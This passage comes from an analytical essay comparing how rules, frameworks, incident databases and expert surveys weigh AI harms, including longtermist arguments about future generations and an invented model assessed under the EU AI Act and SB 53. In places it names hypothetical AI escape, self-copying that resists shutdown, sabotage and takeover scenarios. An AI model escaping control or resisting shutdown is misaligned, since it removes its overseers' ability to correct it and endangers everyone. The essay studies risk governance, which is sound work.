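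Critics answer that longtermists need to show only that the risk might fall, not that it will. *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks* argues that Thorstad's conclusion holds only if we are nearly certain that the risk will never come close to zero. *Extinction risk and longtermism* quotes Nick Beckstead's view that it would be overconfident to give humanity either a very high or a very low chance of surviving for a billion years.

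Even a small chance that risk will fall sharply makes reducing it today much more valuable. Suppose there is a 99% chance that the risk stays at 20% per century forever and a 1% chance that it drops to 0.01% after two centuries. If v is the value of one century, cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth 0.99 × 0.1v + 0.01 × 160v, or about 1.7v, which is 17 times its value under constant risk. If the later risk is instead one in a million, the cut is worth about 160v. Thorstad is right that a high risk today does not by itself make prevention astronomically valuable, but his objections are not strong enough to rule out a safe future.

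### People who would never be born

The second premise is easier to dispute. On a person-affecting view, extinction is bad for the people it kills, but those who are never born lose nothing. Few people think that a couple who decide not to have children have wronged the children they might have had. An assessor who holds this view counts only the deaths and losses of people now alive, which can still justify a great deal of spending on safety.

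The view faces a problem with future people. Suppose a government is choosing between lax and strict rules for AI. Its choice will affect where people work, whom they meet and when they have children. After 200 years, the two policies would have produced entirely different populations. If people have worse lives under the lax policy, but lives still worth living, the policy has not made any of them worse off, because they would not have existed under the strict one. Parfit called this the non-identity problem.

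Taken at face value, the non-identity argument would excuse almost any damage to the distant future. Greaves and MacAskill point out that most of the expected harm from climate change will fall on people not yet born, and that every climate policy changes who those people will be. They think it is clearly wrong to conclude that governments have no duty to act for the sake of those people's welfare.

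One response is a "wide" person-affecting view, which matches people in one population with different people in the other and compares their lives.

| Result of a policy in 200 years | Total view (all lives count) | Narrow person-affecting view | Wide person-affecting view |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 billion people with poor lives, instead of 10 billion others with good ones | Much worse | Worse for nobody | Much worse |
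| Nobody, instead of 10 billion people with good lives | Much worse | Worse for nobody | Worse for nobody |

The wide view fits common convictions better than the other two. On this view, people may remain childless, but it is wrong to leave a ruined world to whoever comes next. An assessor who accepts it should give weight to worsening future lives but not to preventing births.

### Inheriting bad institutions

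AI could worsen future lives without reducing their number. Greaves and MacAskill describe an authoritarian state that develops superintelligence first and uses it to dominate the world. AI police prevent rebellion, an AI army rules out a coup, and the leader hands power to an AI successor that never dies. Billions of people might be born under such a regime, and they would be harmed whether or not it is good to create extra people.

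*Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) uses a case of this kind against Bostrom's rule of thumb that altruists should maximise the chance of avoiding existential catastrophe. Terrorists may soon be able to kill everyone with engineered weapons. A strong world government would cut the risk of extinction this century from 1% to zero, but it would also entrench authoritarian control and make the future 5% less valuable at all later times. Let P be the chance of avoiding catastrophe and K the value of the future if humanity does avoid it. The change in expected value is:

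(P_new − P_old) × K_old + P_new × (K_new − K_old)

If K falls from 100 to 95, this comes to 0.01 × 100 + 1 × (−5), or −4. Bostrom's rule favours the world government even though the government would make the future worse on balance. The government would be worthwhile only if it removed an extinction risk of more than 5%. Someone who gives no weight to preventing births has even more reason to oppose it, since everyone born later would bear the 5% loss.

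Bostrom's defence is that likely futures are either very good or nearly worthless, so little matters except which kind humanity gets. *Beyond Existential Risk* replies that groups with different values might divide the future's resources among themselves, which could produce any result in between. That seems right, and ordinary governments have often produced such results.

It is much less certain that institutions could last for millions of years, but an assessor doesn't have to believe this to count future generations. A constitution or surveillance system that lasted only 150 years would harm people who have no say in it today.

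### Discounting future lives

Another way to resist the argument is to give later lives less weight. At a discount rate of 3% a year, 8 billion lives 200 years from now count as 8 billion ÷ 1.03²⁰⁰, or about 22 million present lives, and 8 billion lives 772 years from now count as less than one. Even a million years with 10 billion lives a century would add up to about 3.3 billion present lives. Greaves and MacAskill's $100 of AI safety spending would then save the equivalent of 0.003 present lives, far fewer than the same amount spent on malaria nets. Greaves and MacAskill accept that even a modest discount rate would defeat their argument.

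It makes sense to discount money because people in the future may be richer, so an extra dollar will matter less to them, and because a benefit due in 200 years may never arrive. Neither is a reason to treat a death as less important because it happens later. Someone in 1826 who discounted lives at 3% a year would have let 369 people die today to save one contemporary. Most moral philosophers reject discounting lives merely for their date, but economists are more divided. Greaves and MacAskill cite a survey of specialists in which 38% agreed with a zero rate.

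The risk of human extinction is a legitimate reason to discount, and Thorstad's model in effect does this. But a 20% risk per century implies a discount rate of only 0.22% a year. Extinction risk would justify a 3% rate only if it were about 95% per century. Some economists think the risk is far lower. According to *Extinction risk and longtermism*, Yew-Kwang Ng thinks that even Nicholas Stern's figure of 0.1% a year is at least ten times too high.

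A person may also owe more to contemporaries than to strangers in the distant future, much as parents owe more to their own children. That could justify giving people now alive some extra weight, but not a weight that halves every 23 years, because someone born in 2300 is no more of a stranger to us than someone born in 2200.

### Tiny probabilities of vast value

The fourth premise faces a different objection. Greaves and MacAskill imagine a choice between saving 1,000 lives for certain and taking a one-in-a-trillion chance of saving a quintillion (10¹⁸). The gamble saves a million lives in expectation, a thousand times as many. But it will almost certainly fail, in which case the 1,000 people die and no one is saved. Philosophers call a theory fanatical if it always requires such gambles.

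Beckstead and Teruji Thomas have shown that rejecting fanaticism also has a difficult consequence. Imagine a series of gambles that starts with saving 1,000 people for certain. Each later gamble is 1% less likely to succeed than the one before but would save ten times as many people. Every step looks like an improvement, since a 99% chance of saving 10,000 people seems better than the certainty of saving 1,000. After about 2,750 steps, the chance of success is one in a trillion. Anyone who still prefers the original option has to refuse a slightly lower chance of success at some step, however many more people it would save.

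Greaves and MacAskill also argue that the relevant probabilities are not so small. They put the chance that $1 billion would avert an AI catastrophe at 1 in 100,000, whereas people routinely wear helmets and seat belts to avoid risks of one in a million. They concede that the argument is weaker for individuals. If $10 billion lowers the risk by 1 in 100,000, someone who gives $10,000 has a one-in-100-billion chance of averting a catastrophe.

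However, the comparison with seat belts covers only the chance of preventing the catastrophe. The size of the benefit depends on the chance that humanity would go on to have an enormous future. A one-in-a-trillion chance of filling the Milky Way would be enough to produce the main estimate of 10²⁴ lives. On that basis, the chance that $1 billion both averts a catastrophe and leads to such a future is 1 in 10¹⁷, which is lower than the odds behind any everyday precaution.

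The lowest estimate, 10¹⁴ lives, doesn't have this problem, because it assumes only that humanity lasts as long as other mammal species. It is therefore the best one for a practical assessment. With this estimate, the argument supports spending on AI safety, but malaria nets are a better use of money than the asteroid and pandemic programmes.

### Future people in law

World leaders have promised to protect future generations, but in terms too general to decide cases like these. In the United Nations' *Declaration on Future Generations* (2024), they pledge to safeguard the needs and interests of "all those generations that do not yet exist", promote forward-looking impact assessments and reduce the risks of emerging technologies. The declaration doesn't mention AI by name, set a threshold or explain how to weigh a future life against a present one. A government could give future people full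 weight or 1% and keep the promise either way. UN members will review progress during the General Assembly session that begins in 2028. The Stimson Center's *Governing AI for the Future of Humanity* looks at how governments could combine the declaration with the AI provisions of the Global Digital Compact, which they adopted at the same time.

None of the AI rules described in earlier sections requires assessors to count future generations. Article 27 of the EU's AI Act requires assessors to identify the people and groups a system is likely to affect, and California's law counts casualties and damage from a single incident. An assessor could read "society as a whole", in the EU's definition of systemic risk, to include later generations, but the definition doesn't require it.

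A German climate case shows how a court can give weight to the future. Germany's 2019 climate act required emissions to fall to at least 55% below 1990 levels by 2030, but set no yearly limits after 2030. In March 2021, the Federal Constitutional Court found the act partly unconstitutional, and its *Constitutional complaints against the Federal Climate Change Act partially successful* (2021) summarises the reasoning. The court held that the constitution obliges the state to act against climate change, and that the world can emit only a limited amount of carbon dioxide to meet the Paris temperature target. The more Germany emits before 2030, the harsher the later restrictions on nearly every part of life will have to be. The court concluded that one generation may not use up much of this carbon budget while bearing little of the burden itself, and leave the next with drastic reductions to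 make. It gave parliament until the end of 2022 to specify how reductions would continue after 2030.

The Federal Constitutional Court's *Headnotes to the Order of the First Senate of 24 March 2021* (2021) and the accompanying reasons explain that the state has a duty to protect future generations, but that people not yet born hold no fundamental rights. The successful complainants were living people, some of them children, who would face Germany's future restrictions. The judges rejected the same claim from residents of Bangladesh and Nepal because those restrictions would not apply to them. Environmental associations could not sue on nature's behalf. In effect, the ruling covers harm to individuals over their whole lives, so it protects later generations only where their interests coincide with those of today's young people.

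A similar argument could apply to AI. Suppose a government signed a 40-year contract for one AI system to run its courts, and closed the schools that train judges. A 20-year-old could object that the contract takes away a choice that citizens will need when she is 50. The German judges required a significant risk of serious and irreversible restrictions, not proof that the later burden would be unbearable. They also refused to let the state excuse itself by pointing to other countries' emissions. AI developers and governments in a race are likely to make a similar excuse about their competitors.

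The comparison is weaker in other respects. Scientists can estimate a carbon budget, but there is no agreed measure of how much control a country can hand over before it can no longer take it back. The German ruling also depends on a constitutional article that protects the natural foundations of life, not political institutions. And if the harm would not begin for 150 years, no living person could bring a complaint about it.

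Legislators could still borrow the remedy of making parliament plan beyond the date its own rules ran out. *Beyond Existential Risk* suggests adding reauthorisation clauses to major laws and treaties, so that these lapse unless lawmakers renew them. If permission to use an AI system in the courts lapsed every ten years, people not yet born would eventually get to vote on it.

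## Who is harmed in recorded incidents, and which risks experts and the public put first

The case for counting future generations depends on events that nobody has observed. By contrast, public databases now contain thousands of records of harms that AI has already caused. These records, and surveys that ask experts to rank risks, give more weight to some kinds of victims than to others.

### The subject most directly harmed

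*Whose Risks Count?* uses 9,001 incidents from three databases, covering January 2016 to September 2026. A language model labelled each incident, and a human coder who checked 100 of them agreed closely with its labels. One label identifies the subject, the living entity that suffered the harm. The subject can be an individual, a group, society, an organisation or nature.

Each incident gets only one type of subject, the one "most directly harmed". In November 2024, for example, changes to Google's search algorithms cut traffic to independent Turkish news outlets by 60–80%. The outlets are the subject here. The Turkish public also has an interest in a free press, but the rule leaves the public out because any harm to it came through the outlets.

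The rule could cause much societal harm to be undercounted. Among the incidents that the researchers could compare with company filings, they classed 169 as social system harms, which damage public information, democratic processes or the distribution of power. They labelled society as the subject in only 63 of these, so a count based on that label alone would miss the other 106. Some of those 106 labels are probably right, since mass surveillance may target a single minority.

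The researchers also count incidents rather than victims. They treat a continuous episode as one incident, so the Dutch childcare benefits scandal would count once, even though nearly 35,000 parents were wrongly accused. But if newspapers reported 500 suicides after separate conversations with a chatbot, those could count as 500 incidents.

### What companies tell investors

Companies registered with the US Securities and Exchange Commission must disclose risks that a reasonable investor would consider important. The researchers found 1,901 incidents for which a company involved had made filings both before and after. In half of them, no company involved had disclosed the type of risk behind the incident, before it happened or in the next filing.

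| Incidents | Share with a type of risk that companies never disclosed |
|---|---|
| Harm to individuals or organisations | 41% |
| Harm to groups | 53% |
| Harm to society | 78% |
| System failures, such as errors and security flaws | 33% |
| Social system harms | 98% |

The first three rows also show that society was the subject in at most about a quarter of the 1,901 incidents, because a larger fraction would have made the overall share exceed 50%.

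The researchers' explanation builds on the problem Smuha described. Because damage to public debate rarely gives any one person a claim, it may cost the company little. Even when companies disclose a risk, they often present themselves as the victim. For 245 of 383 disclosed incidents involving AI safety and system failures, the relevant passages in the filings named only the company as harmed.

Chance does not explain the gap. When the researchers shuffled risk types among each company's incidents, companies appeared to have disclosed 29% of social system harms in advance, compared with the actual 1%. The 98% figure, however, depends on how finely the researchers divide risks. With seven broad categories instead of 24, it falls to 58%, because a warning about chatbot errors then counts as a warning about damage to public information. The comparison also leaves out private companies, including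 OpenAI, which the researchers link to more incidents than any registered company except Alphabet.

### Scoring harm by who suffers it

Vei, Giudici and colleagues (2025), in *AI Harmonics*, use incident records to decide which kinds of harm need attention first. They started with 816 expert annotations, which sort harms into nine categories and victims into nine groups. They then ranked the groups by how severe they took harm to each group to be, from artists and content creators (1) to the general public (9). Each category of harm gets a score:

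AIH = ∫₀¹ ℓ(x) dx

Here x is the cumulative share of the category's recorded harms, starting with the lowest-ranked group, and ℓ(x) is the rank reached at that point, divided by the number of groups. With nine groups, the integral equals (average rank − 0.5) / 9. If half of a category's harms fell on workers (rank 5) and half on the general public (rank 9), the average rank would be 7 and the score 0.72.

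Political and economic harm scored highest, at 0.85, followed by physical and psychological harm at 0.73. Financial and business harm came last, at 0.51.

The score mainly measures how highly Vei and colleagues ranked the victims, though they describe it as a measure of how concentrated harm is among those most severely affected. A category whose harms all fell on artists would score 0.06, the lowest possible, even though the harm could not be more concentrated. The score would be 0.94 if the harms all fell on the general public instead. Reversing the ranking would cut the score for political and economic harm from 0.85 to 0.15.

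Vei and colleagues call their ranking illustrative and let users choose their own. When they swapped up to five pairs of neighbouring groups, the order of the categories barely changed. With no restriction on the ranking, however, the score for political and economic harm could be anywhere from 0.13 to 0.86. Assessors therefore have to decide for themselves, before calculating anything, whether harm to the general public is worse than harm to vulnerable groups, which rank two places lower.

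### Events that have not happened

Incident records cannot show how likely an unprecedented disaster is. The coding rules in *Whose Risks Count?* exclude harms that people only fear, and they should, because a list of incidents would otherwise fill up with predictions. But if an AI-assisted pandemic had a 1% chance of happening each year, there would still be a 90% chance of seeing none in the period the databases cover. Even if the yearly chance were 20%, there would be about a 9% chance of seeing none. Human extinction could never appear in the records, because nobody would be left to record it. Past years are also a poor guide when models are becoming more capable.

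Gradual harms are also hard to record, because they often have no date or identifiable victim. An earlier version of MIT's *AI Incident Tracker* showed no more than three socioeconomic or environmental incidents in any year. These low counts may reflect what people report more than how much harm occurs. MIT warns that reports to the database it uses are voluntary and vary in quality.

Recording near misses would help experts estimate the risk of sudden disasters. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) defines incidents to include events that could have caused harm. If a register showed 20 serious near misses a year, and experts judged that each had a 1-in-1,000 chance of becoming a catastrophe, the yearly risk of catastrophe would be about 2%. The 1-in-1,000 figure would still be a judgment, but experts could base it on what stopped each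 event from getting worse.

### What 272 experts ranked first

For risks without a useful record, assessors have to rely on judgment. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 272 AI experts using the Delphi method, in which participants answer anonymously, see the group's answers and reasons, and may then revise their own. The survey ran for three rounds from September to November 2025, and 214 experts completed all three.

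For each risk in their field, the experts divided 100 percentage points among five severity levels, from negligible (1) to catastrophic (5). They considered the next five years, assuming that governments and companies took no new AI-specific precautions. These five of the 24 risks had the highest average severity.

| Risk | Average severity | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% |
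| Competitive dynamics (a race to develop AI) | 3.49 | 16.6% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% |
| Power centralisation | 3.47 | 18.0% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% |

The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophe. Assuming practical, cost-effective precautions, they still gave every risk at least a 5% chance.

These figures are high partly because the scale sets the threshold for catastrophe at 1 million deaths. Saeri and colleagues note that forecasters in tournaments that set it at 800 million gave probabilities of only 0.01% to 0.35% by 2030. The figures also depend on who was asked. Specialists in a risk tend to give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than experienced forecasters do, and people who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may be unusually worried about it.

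### One level for a million deaths and the end of democracy

The scale covers ten kinds of harm. The table shows four of them at the top three levels.

| Level | Deaths | Financial loss | Democracy | Rights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3. Substantial | 1 to 99 | $1 million to $100 million | Systematic voter suppression | Major violations affecting thousands |
| 4. Severe | Up to 1 million | $100 million to $10 billion | Authoritarian takeover | Systematic violations or near-total suppression, affecting up to millions |
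| 5. Catastrophic | Over 1 million, or an existential threat | $100 billion to over $10 trillion | Global democratic collapse or authoritarian lock-in | Complete abolition, or a catastrophe affecting millions across continents |

Level 5 therefore includes harm to individuals, to societies and to humanity as a whole. An expert who expects AI to kill 2 million people and one who expects it to kill everyone would give the same answer, although the second outcome involves 4,000 times as many deaths. The scale also cannot give extra weight to people who would never be born.

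Financial losses qualify for the scale's top level much more easily than deaths do. At the US Department of Transportation's value of $14.2 million per life, a $100 billion loss is equivalent to about 7,000 deaths, but the scale puts it at the same level as more than a million deaths. This may help explain why inequality and unemployment still had an 11% chance of catastrophe even with precautions. The scale also has a gap between levels 4 and 5, where a $50 billion loss would fall. Saeri and colleagues had raised the threshold for a catastrophic loss from $10 billion, partly because cybercrime already costs more than that each year.

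Averaging the levels also affects the ranking. A risk that is certain to cause substantial harm scores 3, and so does one with a 50% chance of negligible harm and a 50% chance of catastrophe. If the harm is death, the first kills at most 99 people, while the second has more than 500,000 expected deaths. For the same reason, AI misalignment, in which systems act against human goals, missed the top five despite about a 17% chance of catastrophe. False information made the top five with a 12.8% chance because the experts gave it more weight at the middle levels.

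Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that harms at the same level may not be equivalent. They suggest that authoritarian lock-in, a regime nobody can remove, might belong with more than 100 million deaths. Suppose the scale had a sixth level for such outcomes, and one-sixth of the 18% chance for power centralisation moved there from the fifth. Power centralisation's average score would rise by 0.03 to 3.50, putting it first if the other scores stayed the same. The top five scores are within 0.05 of each other, so their order is too sensitive to such changes to guide a budget.

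The scale also has no category for psychological harm or emotional dependence. Overreliance on AI and its unsafe use ranked 20th by average severity, but eighth when all the experts could choose their three greatest concerns from the full list. Saeri and colleagues suggest that the experts may have weighed concerns the scale doesn't fully capture, or that risks outside their own field may have seemed more striking to them. Weapons and cyberattacks were the most common choice, but only 26.8% of the experts chose them, so there was no consensus on what to address first.

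### Whether talk of extinction distracts from present harms

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested some critics' claim that warnings about extinction draw attention away from people whom AI is already harming. In survey experiments with 10,800 people, participants read news headlines about AI's catastrophic risks, its present harms or its benefits. The headlines about catastrophic risks made people more concerned about catastrophe but no less concerned about present harms. Participants worried more about present harms, such as bias, misinformation and job losses, than about catastrophe.

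Gilardi concluded in the University of Zurich's announcement that public debate "shouldn't be 'either-or'". *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* cites the experiments to support the broader claim that concern about one harm from AI usually goes along with concern about others.

Later research suggests that warnings about extinction may be less effective at engaging the public. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested campaign messages and report that concern rises when messages focus on jobs, relationships and mental health. They argue that campaigns about extinction have not produced lasting public engagement. Their organisations want the public to engage with AI policy, so they have a practical reason to find out which messages work, but also a stake in the result.

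The experiments are good evidence against the claim that extinction warnings make people care less about present harms. They are much weaker evidence about institutions, because people can worry about both risks at once, but time a safety team spends on one is unavailable for the other. To test the claim for institutions, researchers would need to track budgets, staff time and legislation, and see whether organisations that did more about extinction then did less about present harms.

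## One AI model assessed under each rule

A safety team that has to divide its time between several risks would set different priorities depending on which of the earlier rules it followed. The differences are easiest to see with a single invented model. It is a general-purpose model with 100 million users, and its developer trained it with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, so both the EU's and California's rules for the most capable models apply. All the figures for it are invented. In one year, it has four effects:

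- A (loans): a European bank uses the model to screen applicants. It approves 60% of majority applicants and 42% of 10,000 minority applicants, a gap that amounts to 1,800 loans.
- B (health advice): the model's wrong advice kills 200 users in separate homes and on separate days.
- C (attack): there is a 1-in-1,000 chance that the model helps a novice make a nerve agent and that one attack kills 5,000 people in a city of 5 million.
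- D (extinction): there is a 1-in-1,000,000 chance that the model escapes its developer's control and kills all 8 billion people.

### What each rule covers

"Yes" means the effect falls under the rule's definition or breaks its limit. "No" means the effect is outside the rule's scope or within its limit.

| Rule | A: loans | B: health advice | C: attack | D: extinction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rights rating under Article 27 | Yes | No | No | No |
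| Four-fifths rule | Yes | No | No | No |
| EU systemic risk | No | Unclear | Yes | Yes |
| EU serious incident | Unclear | Yes | Only afterwards | Only afterwards |
| California's SB 53 | No | No | Yes | Unclear |
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework | No | Unclear | Yes | Yes |
| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy | No | No | Unclear | Yes |
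| Individual risk limit (1 in 10,000 a year) | No | No | No | No |
| Frequency-number line, exponent 1 | No | No | Yes | Yes |

Only tests concerned with rights or groups cover the loans. The approval ratio is 0.70, which is below four-fifths, although the four-fifths rule is about hiring and is used here only for comparison. In the matrix used earlier, a very high probability and medium levels for everything else give a rating of high for non-discrimination. The bank will not have to make such an assessment until December 2027. The gap in approvals would be a serious incident only if it breached a law that protects fundamental rights, which the ratio alone does not prove. California's law does not address the gap. The law firm Goodwin's alert *California moves to regulate frontier AI with a focus on catastrophic risk* (2025) contrasts the law's focus with "more immediate risks such as bias,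 misinformation, or privacy concerns".

Article 27 doesn't cover the health advice, because general advice to patients is not among the high-risk uses in Annex III, even when a public hospital offers it. Emergency triage is on that list, so a public hospital that used the same model to decide which emergency patients to treat first would have to assess it. The 200 deaths may not count as a systemic risk under EU law, because weaker models may make the same mistakes. The same doubt applies under OpenAI's newer document, which uses "systemic" to cover both the EU's meaning and California's. In practice, the document addresses four categories of risk, and health advice is not among them.

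The remaining unclear answers depend on how likely or how large a harm has to be to count. SB 53 covers only "material" risks. The table is based on the assumption that a 1 in 1,000 risk is material, and it leaves open whether a 1 in a million risk is. An attack that killed 5,000 people would hardly destabilise global systems, so it may not count as catastrophic under Anthropic's policy. The company's separate safeguards against known chemical weapons could still apply to the model.

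Even a clear "yes" for extinction may have little effect. Anthropic asks developers to show that their systems will not carry out sabotage that makes a later global catastrophe "irreversibly and substantially" more likely, and a rise of 1 in a million might not count as substantial. For OpenAI, the outcome depends on how the model escapes. OpenAI has High and Critical thresholds for a model that improves itself, but none for one that copies itself and resists shutdown without using any capability OpenAI tracks.

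### How the order changes

The three deadly risks change places depending on what the assessor measures.

| Measure | B: health advice | C: attack | D: extinction | Order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected deaths a year | 200 | 5 | 8,000 | D, B, C |
| Chance that anyone dies this year | Almost certain | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in a million | B, C, D |
| Yearly risk to one exposed person | 1 in 500,000 | 1 in a million | 1 in a million | B, then C and D equally |
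| Deaths in one incident | 1 | 5,000 | 8 billion | D, C, B |
| Multiple of the frequency-number limit | Not covered | 500 | 800,000 | D, C |

The health advice has 200 expected deaths and the attack has five, yet every rule limited to single incidents covers the attack but not the health advice. A developer could therefore comply fully with SB 53 without assessing the health advice.

The attack and extinction each add the same 1 in a million to a city resident's chance of dying this year. HSE puts the background risk of death from all causes at about 1 in 100 a year, averaged over a lifetime, so either would raise that risk by one part in ten thousand. All the deadly risks are well below the limit of 1 in 10,000. HSE says its individual limits "rarely bite", partly because wider public concern about a hazard often determines first whether the risk is acceptable.

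Expected deaths from the attack and from extinction are both far above the frequency-number limit of 0.01 a year, though applying this industrial criterion to extinction again goes beyond its intended use.

### Adding future people

Of the four effects, only extinction would prevent all later lives, so counting those lives raises it above the others. How far it rises depends on the assumed future. The last column gives the yearly chance of extinction at which D would be only as bad as the 200 deaths from health advice.

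| Lives that count | Expected lives lost through D | Chance at which D equals B |
|---|---|---|
| Only people now alive | 8,000 | 1 in 40 million |
| Later lives too, discounted at 3% a year | About 11,000 | 1 in 57 million |
| All lives, with a constant 20% extinction risk per century | 50,000 | 1 in 250 million |
| All lives, if humanity lasts a million years | 100 million | 1 in 500 billion |
| All lives, on Greaves and MacAskill's main estimate | 10¹⁸ | 1 in 5 × 10²¹ |

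The third row uses Thorstad's model of constant risk, and the fourth assumes 10 billion lives a century. Extinction ranks first in every row, so on these figures an assessor who ranks risks by expected deaths would put it first even without counting future people. Counting them changes the ranking when the chance of extinction is much smaller. At 1 in 100 million, the health advice would rank above extinction if only people now alive count, but below it under Thorstad's model.

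Someone could accept the 1-in-a-million figure and still be unable to choose a row. HSE faced a small version of this problem when it considered how to compare disasters, noting that assessors might need weights for matters such as the fear of irreversibly affecting future generations, and that there were no generally agreed values for these weights.

### Changing one input at a time

Some of these verdicts would stay the same even with large errors in the figures, while others depend on a single detail. Each row below changes one input and keeps the rest fixed.

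| Change | What becomes different | What stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| A: the bank approves 48% of minority applicants | The ratio is 0.80, so the bank passes the four-fifths test | The gap is still 1,200 loans, and the rights rating can still be high |
| B: all 200 victims are among 1 million users who ask about insulin doses | Their yearly risk is 1 in 5,000, twice the individual limit | Expected deaths are still 200 |
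| B: all 200 die on one day after a faulty update | The deaths exceed the frequency-number limit 20,000 times | SB 53 still doesn't cover them |
| C: the attack is on a town of 40,000 | Each resident's risk is 1 in 8,000, above the individual limit | Expected deaths are still 5 |
| C: the attack kills 900 people | It is no longer severe under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | SB 53 and OpenAI's newer document still cover it |
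| D: the chance is 1 in 50 million | Expected deaths fall to 160, below B | It still exceeds the frequency-number limit 16,000 times |

The result under the individual limit depends heavily on whom the assessor counts as exposed. The risk from the health advice is below the limit only because the assessor divided 200 deaths by all 100 million users, most of whom may never ask a dangerous question. If all the victims came from a group of fewer than 2 million people, that group's risk would exceed the limit. An assessor therefore needs to know who the victims are likely to be before using the limit.

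Extinction is almost the reverse case, because dividing its victims into groups makes no difference. The probability of extinction would have to rise a hundredfold to reach the individual limit, and expected deaths would then be 800,000 a year.

The same number of people die in the faulty update case. If the deaths count as one incident, they meet the wording of OpenAI's newer definition, which mentions more than 50 fatalities but doesn't list what the model must have done. SB 53 still excludes them because its list of conduct doesn't include mistaken health advice. That list also excluded the 1,000 suicides in the earlier example.

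The verdict on the attack is the most secure. The attack would break the limit whatever exponent the regulator chose, because its chance of 1 in 1,000 is higher than the British criterion allows even for an accident with 50 deaths. Extinction would meet the limit only with an exponent of about 0.28 or less. The ranking of extinction above the health advice is less secure because it depends on a probability that nobody can measure. No existing method could distinguish an overestimate by a factor of 39, which would leave the ranking unchanged, from one by a factor of 41, which would reverse it.

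Verdicts can also change for reasons unrelated to how dangerous a model is. An equally dangerous model trained with slightly less than 10²⁶ operations would not be a frontier model, so SB 53's main definition would not cover the attack. Public.Law's *Labor Code section 1107* reproduces a parallel Californian definition that refers to a "foundation model" instead, so the risk could still count under that definition if the developer had also trained a larger model. OpenAI's figure of "thousands" may change too, since Constantin reported in August 2026 that the company was rewriting the Preparedness Framework.

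### What the rules share and where they differ

In nearly every case, the organisation responsible for the risk also supplies the evidence about it. The bank rates its own effect on applicants, the developer decides whether a 1-in-a-million risk is material, and a chemical company estimates how often its plant might explode. The rules also cover most risks separately, so a developer could stay within each limit and still run a product that refuses loans unfairly, kills some of its users and slightly endangers everyone else.

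The thresholds differ most in how they treat probability. SB 53 and the companies' definitions give at most a figure for how much harm counts, and leave the likelihood to judgment. The individual limit sets a likelihood, regardless of how many people face it. Only the frequency-number line sets a likelihood for each size of disaster, and it is the hardest to apply to AI. Developers mostly avoid this difficulty by testing what a model can do. If the model can guide a novice through making a nerve agent, it crosses OpenAI's threshold whether the yearly chance of an attack is 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 100,000. OpenAI's newer document, however, commits the company to estimating both the severity and the probability of harm from chemical weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, but not yet from manipulation.

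The consequences of crossing a threshold also vary. Under the four-fifths rule, an employer may have to justify its test. California requires a large developer to publish its assessment. A company may have to delay a release under its own framework, and a plant may have to close if it exceeds the British individual limit.

The rules differ in how they aggregate harm. The four-fifths rule averages results within each group, so it can't detect which minority applicants the bank treated worst. Mantelero's method keeps each right separate. SB 53 adds up victims within an incident but not across incidents, so 200 deaths count as 200 separate incidents. Expected deaths combine all causes of death but give no weight to the 1,800 loans. Including the loans would require deciding how many refusals are as bad as one death, and under limited aggregation there may be no such number.

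If the developer could afford only one project, which would halve one of the four risks, these differences would affect which it chose. Halving the chance of extinction would save 4,000 expected lives a year, compared with 100 for the health advice and 2.5 for the attack. Halving the approval gap would give minority applicants 900 more loans. The extinction project is clearly best by expected deaths, but no test could confirm that the chance had fallen from 1 in a million to 1 in 2 million. A very large study might be able to confirm 100 fewer deaths from health advice. A team that worked only from published capability thresholds would probably choose to reduce the risk of an attack, which has the fewest expected deaths of the three fatal risks but the clearest test.

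A rule can use more than one unit of harm. In its now-withdrawn guidance for chemical sites, HSE told inspectors to accept good practice as sufficient only if the societal risk was broadly acceptable and no group or individual faced a relatively high risk that the operator could reasonably reduce. For the invented model, the first condition would rule out the attack and extinction, and the second would protect the insulin users. Neither would cover the loans, or the 200 deaths if these were spread evenly among all users.
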